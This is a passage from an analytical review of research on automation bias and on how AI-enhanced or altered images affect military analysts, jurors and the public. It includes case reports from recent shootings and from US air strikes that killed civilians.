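Military education is one possible reason. Kahn and colleagues favour it but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets were also much better at the task. The statistical adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. AI tools also became far more familiar in the three years between the two surveys. Cadets were warier about AI's accuracy. More of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way.

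For a real operations room, how often the advice was wrong may matter more than any of this. People would soon stop listening to advice that is wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. People could therefore be especially likely to believe a very good system on the rare occasions when it fails. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, where people miss something because no machine pointed it out.

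People can overtrust machine advice even when they imagine that lives are at stake. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants distinguish enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation, with a robot as adviser. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and participants trusted the most humanlike version only modestly more than the least humanlike one.

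### Experts doing their own kind of work

Cadets are students, so experienced analysts might do even better. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) offer some support for this in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, where they counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not.

Five of the studies that found bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave medical students and other trained people tasks that did not match their work. Three tested experts on tasks like their own and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks like their own. (The breakdown adds up to ten studies with bias, not nine, so the counts are approximate.)

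Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no reason to check the machine's work. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. Several that found bias asked for predictions, which are harder to check than a statement about what a picture shows. The review also warns that searching through images is tiring, and that tired people may look only where the AI has pointed. An analyst eight hours into a shift of watching drone video may do the same, even with a strong incentive to get the answer right.

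The published experiments don't seem to include working imagery analysts. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* mentions an experiment by Blaha and colleagues in which people searched satellite imagery with the help of a software agent. The task resembles analysts' work, but the experiment isn't evidence about analysts themselves. People in other professions have been tested. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists compared a picture of the prescribed medicine with a picture of the pills dispensed, helped by an imperfect recognition system. An equivalent experiment for analysts would use pictures of vehicles whose identity somebody had confirmed on the ground.

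Expertise may protect people better against bad advice than against false detail. An expert can reject the label "missile launcher" because the vehicle has the wrong number of axles. But if a network has redrawn the axles, the expert will be judging from invented detail, and may reach the wrong answer faster than a beginner would.

### Does a more realistic picture raise trust?

The closest known test of this question is an experiment reported in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001). Sixteen military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched the terrain for camouflaged targets. The display showed the terrain at two levels of realism. Cues on the display pointed to some of the targets and were correct either 100% or 75% of the time.

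The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. This "attentional tunnelling" weakened when the cues were less reliable. An enhanced picture might similarly lead an analyst to focus on a crisp vehicle and miss a blurred figure beside it, even if every detail of the vehicle was correct.

The 2001 paper reports that when the cues were reliable, people relied on them more if the picture was more realistic. However, *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) states that realism had no direct influence on trust in the display. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) attributes the effects of realism to the targets being harder to see. All three probably report the same experiment, because their descriptions match so closely.

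Yeh's explanation accounts for the apparent conflict. Camouflaged vehicles blend in better with more detailed terrain, so participants had more trouble seeing them and relied more on the cues. Relying on cues that are always right is also not a mistake. With only 16 participants, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate direct effect of realism on trust.

Yeh and Wickens measured trust in cues placed over the scenery, whereas the worry about enhanced pictures is that people will trust the scenery itself. Generative enhancement also usually makes an object look clearer. If people rely on outside help when they can't see well, a falsely clear picture might make them less willing to accept a correct warning from another source.

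### Advice about a picture and a picture that has changed

Suppose a screen shows a blurred vehicle labelled "missile launcher: 90%". An analyst who sees nothing resembling a launch tube can overrule the label. But if the software has drawn a tube into the picture, an analyst checking the label will see false evidence that supports it. The analyst can then discover the error only by checking the original picture or another source, such as a second sensor.

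An altered picture may also not look like a machine's output. The cadets could lower their trust because they were told that the adviser was an AI still in testing. An analyst who receives a sharpened picture without a label has no such cue to prompt either healthy scepticism or algorithm aversion. The switching rates from the aircraft experiments therefore can't serve as estimates for enhanced pictures. They could be too low, because false detail is harder to check than advice, or too high, because an enhanced picture doesn't openly contradict an answer the viewer has already given.

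One finding that seems likely to carry over is that people rely on machines more when the picture is less informative. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports a test in which people compared two faces while seeing a face-recognition program's decision. Depending on that decision, their accuracy ranged from 79% to 81% for bare faces and from 63% to 70% for masked ones. Analysts and detectives turn to enhancement because the original image does not show enough, so they probably use it when they are easiest to sway.

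Good average performance can hide harm in individual cases, both with machine advice and with enhanced pictures. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 94 people to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. Advice from a program that was right about 93% of the time generally made people more accurate, but on the pairs the program got wrong, they did worse than people did without advice.

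The most closely related experiment with altered pictures was about memory. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), people saw pictures or videos, some of them altered by AI, and then rated how confident they were in what they remembered.

| What people saw | Average confidence in false memories |
|---|---|
| Control | 4.54 |
| AI video made from an unedited picture | 4.38 |
| AI-edited picture | 5.03 |
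| AI video made from an AI-edited picture | 5.41 |

Only the videos made from edited pictures differed significantly from the control. Confidence in memories that were not false did not change significantly, so the altered material did not make people surer of everything. Videos made from unedited pictures did not raise confidence in false memories, which suggests that the changed content mattered more than the vividness of video.

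This supports the idea that altered pictures can make people confidently wrong. But the researchers edited the pictures on purpose, whereas an enhancement tool is designed to stay close to the scene. Remembering a picture is also different from examining one on a screen.

No published experiment seems to have varied generative enhancement and measured how sure viewers became. The two-answer design would suit this task. Participants would judge a blurred picture, see an enhanced version instead of advice, and judge again. A comparison group would see an interpolated version, to separate the effect of generated detail from that of getting a second look. If the experimenter knew which enhanced pictures contained false detail, how often participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one could be compared directly with rates of automation bias.

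### Judging the original first

An obvious remedy is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's advice. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view, and that letting them form one first can improve their decisions. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites similar evidence from medical imaging that people rely too much on a computer's marks, especially when the marks are there from the start rather than added after a first judgment.

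*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test, and its results are more mixed. It compared two ways of showing a program's answers to 86 people. In one, the answer appeared alongside each pair of faces. In the other, people judged the pair first, saw the program's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their minds. The program was wrong on three pairs in every 40.

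| Share of all decisions | Advice alongside the faces | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after seeing wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Wrong in the same way as the program, so no advice appeared | – | 1.92% |
| Wrong although the program was right | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Judging each pair before seeing the program's answer cut the number of people who accepted wrong advice by more than half. But when a person and the program made the same mistake, nothing alerted the person to it. Including these shared mistakes, people who judged first ended up wrong on about 38% of the pairs that the program got wrong, compared with 28% when they saw its answer from the start. They made up for this on the pairs that the program got right, and the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

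Shared mistakes could be a particular problem with enhancement. If an analyst expects launchers at a certain site and the network is biased toward showing them there, a match between the two would feel like confirmation even though it isn't independent evidence.

Even so, recording a judgment of the original first lets a supervisor see how much of an analyst's confidence came from processing, which these accuracy figures don't measure. For example, an analyst might write "launcher, 25%" after looking at the original and "launcher, 77%" after looking at the enhanced version. The supervisor couldn't work out the change from the second figure alone. Judging the original first takes perhaps a minute per picture, which is hard to spare during live video but not when assessing a building. Analysts can't do it if the camera sharpens the image itself and nobody keeps the original.

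Letting people choose when to get help does not seem to solve the problem. In another of these experiments, 80 people could ask for the program's answer, and did so on 26.5% of the pairs. They were more likely to follow an answer they had asked for than one that appeared automatically, and their overall accuracy did not improve. People ask for help when they are unsure, which is also when they are least able to judge whether the answer is right.

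### Telling people how reliable the machine is

In the other set of face-matching experiments, Kokje and colleagues described the same program to people as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. The description did not significantly affect how well people did on the pairs where the program's advice was wrong. There were only 14 such pairs, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

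They then gave 75 people the program's similarity score for the two faces as well as its answer of "match" or "mismatch". Accuracy rose by 1.13%, but only because people did better on pairs the program had judged correctly. The score did not help them catch the program's errors, but it did make them more likely to call their answers "definite".

A single accuracy figure can also mislead when reliability depends on the picture. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes a periscope simulation with an extreme version of this problem. Its program was designed to identify ships with 100% accuracy in clear air, 50% in haze and 0% in fog. Users who relied on its overall accuracy of 50% would trust it too little in clear air and far too much in fog. An enhancement tool's average score has the same weakness, because the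 tool will usually perform best on pictures that need little enhancement.

People can learn when to believe a machine if they get enough practice. *Learning to Trust* (2026) measured this with the expected calibration error, which compares how often an AI was right with how often people believed it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{11} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_{\text{AI}}(B_m) - \text{acc}_{\text{human}}(B_m)\bigr|$$

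Here $B_m$ is the group of trials on which the AI stated a given confidence level, $|B_m|$ is the number of trials in that group and $n$ is the total number of trials. If the AI was right on 90% of the trials in a group and people believed it on 70%, that group has a gap of 0.2. The gap narrowed with practice, even when the experimenters reversed the confidence signal so that high confidence meant low accuracy. This is encouraging for confidence maps, whose figures are often inaccurate. But people need feedback to learn this way, and analysts may seldom get it.

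### Warnings and training

Warning people about AI error made little difference while the AI was still giving advice. In the tissue experiment, people who had been warned misclassified 32% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with 35% for those who had not. The warning had more effect once the AI was gone. People who had worked with it still made its characteristic mistake on 15% of those samples if they had been warned and 24% if they had not, compared with 6% for people who had never had its help. Analysts who spend months with enhanced pictures might similarly repeat a tool's errors when they look at the originals.

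Telling people to disregard a machine is not reliable either. Fysh and Bindemann, whose work both face-matching papers discuss, found that people took an AI's answers into account even when told to ignore them. This is a reason to doubt that an analyst can look at an enhanced picture "for orientation only" and then judge the original without being influenced by it.

The West Point cadets may have done better because of their training, but they were not assigned to it at random. A proper test would randomly assign some analysts to extra training and later compare how often the two groups accepted false detail.

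Fysh and Bindemann also found that after a round with feedback in which the AI was always right, people relied on it more and made more errors when it was wrong. A training course that used only a supplier's best examples could therefore make analysts worse at spotting false detail. Analysts would need to practise on failures as well, with each enhanced picture shown beside the original and a truly sharp photograph of the same scene.

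## Experiments with jurors: how the presentation of video changes judgments

Jurors can't practise on failed enhancements the way an analyst could. They usually see an enhanced exhibit in a single trial and never find out whether the detail in it was real. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which some mock jurors watch original footage, others watch an AI-enhanced version, and all give a verdict. A commentator at the legal news site Above the Law complains of "precious little study" of how enhancing a video affects reasoning in court.

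The evidence is therefore indirect. A few experiments tested whether processed pictures help people recognise faces, and more experiments tested other ways of presenting a video, such as slowing it down.

### Ordinary viewers and enhanced faces

The closest test used still pictures of celebrities. In *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?* (2022), Velan, Fontani and colleagues shrank 30 famous faces to 20 or 32 pixels a side, then enlarged them by a factor of 8 with either a generative network or bicubic interpolation. They asked 135 people to name the faces and excluded nine who left most answers blank or gave joke answers. Each person saw half the faces enlarged by the network and half by interpolation.

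The enhanced faces looked much better, but people recognised them no more often than interpolated ones. On average, interpolation did better by less than one percentage point. Results varied widely between faces. Enhancement raised recognition of Bruce Willis by 32 points but lowered it by 25 for Hillary Clinton, whom the network had made look younger. It also lowered recognition of Tommy Lee Jones by 14 points. His enhanced face looked good, but the network had reshaped his eyes and mouth, which was noticeable only in a side-by-side comparison.

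The figures for single faces are rough. For each face, 96 people saw one version and only 30 saw the other, so chance could easily produce a gap of ten points. The networks are also several years old, and three of the four researchers worked for Amped Software, which makes forensic video tools.

A bigger gap is that the researchers didn't ask viewers how sure they were. Viewers were supposed to leave the answer blank if they didn't recognise a face, and the researchers scored blanks and wrong names the same way. The published accuracy figures therefore can't show whether the sharper faces led people to write wrong names instead of leaving blanks, which would have been a sign of false certainty created by the sharpening.

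*Human identification at a distance*, an honours thesis (Calleja, 2016), did measure confidence. Fifty people compared 120 pairs of faces. One picture in each pair was always of passport quality, and the other was either of passport quality, an untouched surveillance picture, or a surveillance picture restored by software from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. People were least accurate and least confident with the restored pictures. The same software had improved automated face matching, so this is another case where processing that helped automated matching did not help people.

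Calleja's result is evidence against the idea that all enhancement makes viewers more certain. It is weaker evidence about generative tools, because the study used a conventional restoration method, and viewers may be more wary of a picture that looks badly processed than of a crisp, natural-looking one.

Combining pictures has worked better. In Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues (2016), *Enhancing CCTV*, people matched pixelated faces less accurately than clear ones, but averaging several pixelated pictures of the same person made up for the loss. The improvement came from extra recordings, as it does in multi-frame fusion.

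### Slow motion and judged intent

Slowing a video down does not alter the recorded frames, but it can change what viewers think someone intended. Caruso, Burns and Converse showed people footage of a robbery that ended in a shooting. Those who watched in slow motion were more likely to think that the robber had fired intentionally and not by reflex, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016).

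The researchers then used the answers to simulate 1,000 juries of twelve. At regular speed, 39 juries would have begun deliberating with all twelve members ready to convict, compared with 150 in slow motion.

That is roughly a fourfold increase, but it comes from a much smaller difference between individuals. If each juror independently favours conviction with probability $p$, the chance that all twelve do is $p^{12}$, and

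$$0.763^{12} \approx 0.039, \qquad 0.854^{12} \approx 0.150$$

So a rise from about 76% to 85% in the share of people who favour conviction would be enough to roughly quadruple the number of juries that agree to convict before anyone has spoken. Nine points is still a lot in a murder case. But the simulation leaves out juries that start out divided, and most of those also reach a verdict, so slow motion would not necessarily quadruple convictions.

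The bias arose partly because slow motion made viewers feel that the robber had more time to act. Telling them how much time had passed weakened the effect but did not remove it. In four further experiments with 2,737 participants, showing people both speeds also reduced the bias without eliminating it, according to the abstract reproduced in Yirka (2016), *Showing people slow motion video of crime found to distort perceived intent*. These experiments measured judgments of intent and willingness to convict, which differ from confidence in what the video shows.

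Later tests used football officials, with mixed results. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that slow motion raised the odds of a harsher sanction, most clearly for high-impact tackles. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, found no such bias. They showed 80 of England's top officials 60 incidents at full speed, at quarter speed or at both. The officials called the contact deliberate 53.8% of the time after slow motion and 56.3% after full speed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

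Slow motion did have one effect on these officials, making them harsher on incidents that had earned a red card on the field and more lenient on those that had earned a yellow. If the referees on the field were right, slow motion made the officials' decisions more accurate. Mather and Breivik also point out that the American researchers' sports experiment relied on a single clip of a tackle.

This doesn't overturn the finding about the shooting. The officials judge collisions for a living, so their results may not apply to jurors. Every clip also lasted six seconds, so the full-speed versions showed more of the build-up, which may itself have affected judgments. A direct replication with new mock jurors would be better evidence than either football study, but none seems to have been published. For now, slow motion seems likely to bias ordinary viewers, though by an uncertain amount.

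Camera position also affects judgments. The Visual Evidence Lab's *Video's Day in Court*, published by the University of Colorado Boulder in November 2025, cites research in which viewers judged an officer's actions differently in body-camera footage than in dashboard footage of the same incident. It also cites an experiment in which the camera's position during a confession affected the verdicts in simulated trials.

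### What lawyers say before the video plays

Lawyers usually describe a video in their opening statements, before the jury sees it. Park, Feigenson and Cheng tested whether those descriptions change what people see. They used a simplified version of *State of Ohio v. Tensing*, in which a white police officer stood trial for murder after shooting an unarmed Black driver, Samuel DuBose, at a traffic stop.

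Four groups of undergraduates read opening statements from both sides. Each lawyer either told them what they would see in the video or argued the case without describing it, and each group read a different combination. A fifth group read neutral remarks from the judge. Everyone then watched 40 seconds of the real body-camera video, gave a verdict, rated the officer's responsibility, and agreed or disagreed with eight statements about what the video showed.

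The lawyers' descriptions changed people's answers to six of the eight statements, some of which were plainly false. In the video, DuBose puts the key in the ignition before the officer draws his gun. People who had read the prosecutor's description were more likely to say that the gun was already pointing at DuBose's head when he did this. People who had read the defence's description were more likely to say that the officer drew only as he was falling, although he had the gun out while he was still standing at the window.

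The prosecutor's description also made people hold the officer more responsible. Neither description changed verdicts, but 89.5% of the neutral group already found him guilty, which left little room for an increase. The experiment is evidence that a description can change what people think they saw. It leaves open whether descriptions affect verdicts, and it did not address how sure people were.

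Surprisingly, the descriptions influenced judgments about as much on facts that the video made clear as on ambiguous ones. These results give little support to the idea that a sharper picture would protect jurors from a lawyer's suggestions, though eight statements about one video are a small sample.

Jones, Crozier and Strange came closer to testing false detail in an earlier experiment, which Park and colleagues discuss. Participants read an arresting officer's report in which a civilian had a knife, watched a body-camera video in which he didn't, or did both. The report's errors still influenced people who had seen the video, though less than those who had only read the report. If a written error can influence people who have seen the video, an enhanced frame that turns a dark smudge into a blade would presumably be even more persuasive, but nobody has measured by how much.

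### AI-processed video of a speaker

In March 2026, two large experiments found that AI processing made viewers less confident in their judgments. Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, had 2,000 people watch short videos of speakers who were telling the truth or lying about someone they knew. Some videos were unaltered, some smoothed the speaker's skin, adjusted the lighting and added a virtual background, and some replaced the speaker with an animated avatar.

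After each video, people said whether they trusted the speaker, whether the speaker was lying and how confident they were. AI processing lowered both trust and confidence. Accuracy did not change, and people were no more likely to accuse the speakers of lying. The drop was clearest in the second experiment, where each person saw some speakers with AI processing and some without.

This is the opposite of unwarranted certainty, but the task was very different from examining an exhibit. A virtual background or an avatar is obviously artificial, while an enhanced street scene may look like an ordinary good recording. Viewers were also judging honesty, which people do only slightly better than chance even with unaltered video. The second experiment still suggests that contrast makes processing more noticeable. If so, showing jurors the original beside the enhanced version might make them more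 cautious than showing the enhanced version alone.

Sandra Ristovska, who directs the Colorado lab, says in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025) that people will too readily believe a face match made from a poor picture because the picture has gone through AI. That is plausible, but experiments on expert testimony support it only weakly. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023), 250 of 259 participants rated an expert on a firearms algorithm moderately or extremely credible. But 94% of all participants gave the human firearms examiner one of the same two ratings, so they may have trusted anyone the court called an expert.

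### From volunteers to a real jury

Most of these participants were students or other volunteers who judged a short clip alone, with nobody's freedom at stake. Real jurors hear an opposing expert and can watch the video again. Rewatching may help less than it seems, though, because people tend to look at the same parts of the picture each time. The Conversation's *How video evidence is presented in court can hold sway* describes an eye-tracking study in which this habit made viewers overconfident in their first impression.

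Deliberation could weaken or strengthen these effects. One juror who noticed that the officer was still standing could correct the other eleven, but a confident juror who misremembered could also persuade them. None of these experiments on video had participants deliberate, so the size of the effects in a jury room is unknown.

The largest difference between these experiments and enhanced evidence is that enhancement can add detail to the picture, while slow motion and opening statements cannot. A careful viewer of the DuBose video could check the lawyer's claim about the gun and reject it, but even careful viewing of an enhanced video would not reveal that a network had added a gun. False detail could therefore have larger effects, and the usual remedies could be weaker.

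### Do warnings and instructions help?

Only one experiment seems to have tested a jury warning about slow motion. In *Using Video to Judge Criminal Intent*, Rottinghaus showed 106 adults a mock robbery and shooting at normal speed, explicitly warned half of them about slow motion, and then showed everyone the slow version. The warning made no significant difference to their judgments. This result deserves little weight because the experiment appears to be a student project and because everyone saw normal speed first, which may have left little bias for the warning to remove.

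Research on deepfakes, which are videos fabricated with AI, gives stronger evidence that false footage can influence people even after a warning. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 75 people watched a deepfake about a man called John Carter after being told specifically that it was fake. Another 100 watched a control video that said nothing about his guilt. The average guilt rating was 0.87 in the first group, close to "maybe yes", and −0.40 in the second, nearer to "impossible to say". The difference was about one standard deviation ($d = 0.96$).

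This comparison shows how much influence the deepfake kept after a warning. To show that the warning was useless, it would also need a group who saw the same deepfake without one. Still, a juror told "this detail may not be real" gets a much vaguer warning than "this video is fake", and will probably find it harder to act on.

Warnings can also make people doubt genuine footage. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* told participants beforehand that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Just 21.6% picked out only the one fake, while nearly half wrongly flagged more than one video. The wording "at least one" may have encouraged this, but a judge's instruction could easily be just as open-ended. Ristovska fears that if lawyers keep dismissing real videos as fakes, jurors will give authentic footage little or no weight.

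To address both risks, the Visual Evidence Lab's report proposes training judges to ask better questions about where a video came from and what has been done to it, but leaves open who should teach the training and what it should cover. For jurors, it proposes instructions modelled on those that some American courts already require for eyewitness testimony. It acknowledges that existing instructions on eyewitnesses and video have had mixed results, so it proposes that scholars and legal experts draft guidance on the factors that shape how people interpret video, and that researchers then test which problems the guidance can reduce before courts adopt it.

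Those tests would need to include genuine footage as well as enhanced footage with false detail. Suppose 80% of mock jurors believe there was a gun when a network added it to the footage, and 80% believe it when the camera really recorded one. An instruction helps jurors distinguish false detail from real detail if it lowers the first figure to 50% and leaves the second unchanged. If it lowers both to 50%, it has only made jurors more sceptical of footage in general, whether accurate or misleading.

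## Case reports: enhanced pictures in public investigations and misread imagery in air strikes

Outside the laboratory, people have relied on enhanced or misread pictures to look for a killer, accuse strangers and launch missiles. Nobody asked them at the time how sure they were, so outsiders have to infer their confidence from what they wrote and did.

Three recent cases from the United States involve documented AI enhancement, and all unfolded largely on social media. The best-documented military errors are three American air strikes that killed civilians, in which people inferred too much from a picture or relied on old information. No public account suggests that generative enhancement played a part in these strikes.

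### The "much clearer" suspect in Utah

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. Before the arrest, the FBI published six security-camera pictures of a "person of interest". Only one showed his face from the front, according to DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025), and in that one a cap and sunglasses hid much of it.

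Some people ran the pictures through AI tools to clean them up. CBS News reports that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced several "enhancements" and that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, reposted one. On Facebook, the office called it a "much clearer image of the suspect" than others it had seen in the media. Users shared the post more than 1,000 times, according to FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*.

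The tool had added a watch, which appears in none of the FBI's pictures, to the man's left wrist and distorted the flag on his shirt. DW also found a meaningless symbol on his cap and a person in black trousers behind him. In the FBI's picture, the other person wears a light shirt and is walking down the stairs in front of him. Without the original for comparison, only the waxy skin looks odd.

After learning that the picture was artificial, the sheriff's office added a note saying that the picture "appears to be an AI enhanced photo" and might distort glasses, shirt designs and skin. The note, as FOX 13 News quotes it, doesn't mention the watch. The office refused to take the picture down, telling a commenter that government agencies are discouraged from deleting posts. Keeping public records is a fair aim, but the office could have saved a copy and removed the picture from the post.

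Jim Bueermann, a former police chief in California, told FOX 13 that the office probably had an obligation to delete it. He feared that the pictures would bring in false tips, and that people who knew the real suspect might not call if he didn't match the picture they had seen. He also rejected a comparison with police sketches, and he seems right, because a sketch looks like somebody's recollection, while this picture looked like a photograph.

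Some of the generated pictures carried a FOX 13 watermark. The station had not made them, so the tool had presumably copied the watermark from a genuine picture that somebody gave it. A viewer would have seen a news organisation's name on the picture but no notice that a chatbot had redrawn it.

Other people's attempts gave different results. One picture showed a man who looked much older than the 22-year-old suspect, and another showed black shoelaces where the FBI's picture seems to show white ones. Anyone who saw several versions together might have realised how little the original showed about the man's appearance, but most people probably saw only one.

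Police had a suspect, Tyler Robinson, in custody by 12 September, and there is no public evidence that the sheriff's post helped or delayed the arrest. Its clearest effect came after the police mugshot was released, when many users compared it with the AI picture, noticed differences in the ears, mouth and shape of the face, and claimed that the FBI had caught the wrong man. Some of them may already have been looking for a conspiracy, but the differences they pointed to came from the tool, so false detail here led people to doubt an identification rather than make one.

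### The "unmasked" agent and two men called Grove

On 7 January 2026, an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. According to Duke (2026), in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, he wore a mask throughout, and no camera recorded him without it before or after the shooting. The source images were screenshots from a video. PolitiFact found that X users uploaded pictures of the agent and asked Grok to remove the mask, and that Grok filled in part of his face.

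That evening, one of the resulting pictures began to circulate with the name Steve Grove. By the next morning, at least two men with that name were facing a great deal of anger, according to OPB's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). One was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. The other, Steven Grove, owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and woke to find accusations all over his Facebook pages. He also received threats, and Meta shut down his account, according to Misbar (2026).

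The evidence does not establish that the abuse began because people recognised Grove's face in the picture Grok generated. OPB could not establish where the name came from, and none of the published accounts describes anybody matching the face to a photograph of either man. The gun-shop owner pointed out that he has 20 inches of hair, which suggests that the people attacking him had searched for the name without closely checking his appearance.

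The picture may still have made people more confident in the name than they should have been, even though it identified no one. A name alone is obviously a rumour, but a name under a sharp portrait looks like the result of an identification, so people may have assumed that somebody had done that work. An experimenter could test this by showing one group the name alone and another the name with the generated face, then asking both groups how likely it is that the named man was the agent.

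The *Star Tribune* stated that the agent had no known affiliation with the newspaper, and it named a different man, Jonathan Ross, as the agent. *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (Thompson, 2026) reported this at a time when officials had not released a name. Because the agent was masked in the source image, comparing it with the generated face could show only that the lower half of the face was invented, and ordinary reporting was needed to identify him.

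Using the same picture more cautiously would not have been much safer. This episode prompted Cooper and Farid to test faces drawn in this way, and they found that the faces often fail to match the right person.

### A headless agent in the US Senate

On 24 January 2026, immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. A bystander, apparently a woman in a pink coat, filmed the struggle from across the street. Somebody took a frame from about 63 seconds into her video, enlarged the dark, blurred area around Pretti and ran it through an AI tool that nobody has publicly identified.

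The AI-altered picture showed an agent kneeling beside Pretti with no head and no hands. Another agent's hand, sharp enough to show a wedding ring, appeared where the head should have been. A boot looked something like a block of ice. Thompson, in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, found these errors by laying the picture over the frame it came from. The wedding ring is the most instructive because a careful viewer might well take such fine detail as a sign of a good recording.

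The picture spread widely, and Kay Burley, a former Sky News presenter, shared it. On 29 January, Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. His office admitted the mistake the next day. A spokesperson told AFP that staff had not realised the picture had been "slightly edited" (*'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate*, 2026).

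That description understates the change, since one man in the picture has no head. Nobody in the office seems to have noticed, or at least nobody stopped it. Viewers may have looked at Pretti and the gun pointed at him and ignored the figure beside them, much as Yeh and Wickens's participants focused on what the display had highlighted. Whatever the reason, if a missing head can get past a senator's staff, a slightly altered rifle or vehicle could probably get past many people.

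However, Durbin's main claim did not depend on the false detail. Genuine videos show Pretti falling to the ground next to an agent holding a handgun, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026). Staff accepted a bad picture of an event that had other evidence behind it, so the case can't show that the enhancement changed what they believed.

More troublingly, some other viewers thought the picture showed a gun in Pretti's right hand. AFP reports that analysis of the verified footage showed he was holding a phone. He had been carrying a legally registered gun, but Thompson established from the original videos that another agent had already taken it by the moment in the frame. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had reportedly said that he was "brandishing" a gun, so some viewers probably expected to see one. The tool may have produced only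 a sharp but ambiguous object, which they interpreted to fit what they had heard.

The fact-checkers resolved the question by going frame by frame through several videos shot from different angles, rather than by sharpening one. The videos showed the moment of the disarming, which the enhanced frame did not.

### Uruzgan, 2010: from "child" to "adolescent"

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, the crew of an American aircraft noticed three vehicles a few kilometres from a US special forces team in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The vehicles were carrying civilians, including women and children. A Predator drone followed them for more than three hours. The drone's crew sat at a base in Nevada. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent their observations by text chat. The team's commander on the ground relied on what others told him by radio.

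A transcript obtained by the *Los Angeles Times* shows that the crew at first voiced their doubts about an unclear infrared picture. The pilot asked whether an object was a rifle. The camera operator answered that it might just be a warm spot where someone had been sitting, and the pilot said he had been hoping to make out a rifle.

The crew treated signs of civilians differently. When the screeners reported a child, the camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call children but not rifles. When the passengers got out to pray, the crew took it as a sign that they were fighters. In later exchanges, "children" became "adolescents", and a crew member said that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

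Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, killing as many as 23 people. The attack stopped after the aircrews saw women among the survivors.

Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US Army, concluded that the ground commander had not clearly understood who was in the vehicles. He blamed the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" and the command posts' failure to give the commander the analysis suggesting that the vehicles were not a threat. So at least some of the necessary doubt existed in Florida and in the command posts, but it did not reach the commander.

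No tool had sharpened the warm spot into a rifle. But a generative tool would have to fill in detail for a mark that could be either, and this crew would have welcomed the sight of a rifle barrel. No one knows whether the screeners would then have challenged it.

### Kabul, 2021: eight hours of watching the wrong car

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces were expecting another attack. They had an intelligence warning about a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city, and used drones to follow one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

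The people watching saw men load containers into the car and took them for explosives. A *New York Times* investigation later concluded that the containers held water. When Ahmadi reached his family's courtyard, a drone fired a missile that killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and found no violation of law. He attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child in the courtyard about two minutes before the missile launch, but Said thought the child was easy to miss at the time unless an analyst was looking for one.

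Several small misreadings can add up to a lot of unwarranted confidence. Suppose the chance that a particular white Corolla carries a bomb is 1%. The driver then does five things, such as making a stop and picking up a package, that aid workers and bombers are equally likely to do. An analyst who treats each as twice as likely for a bomber multiplies the odds by $2^5 = 32$, from 1:99 to 32:99. This raises the probability to 24%, though it should have stayed at 1%.

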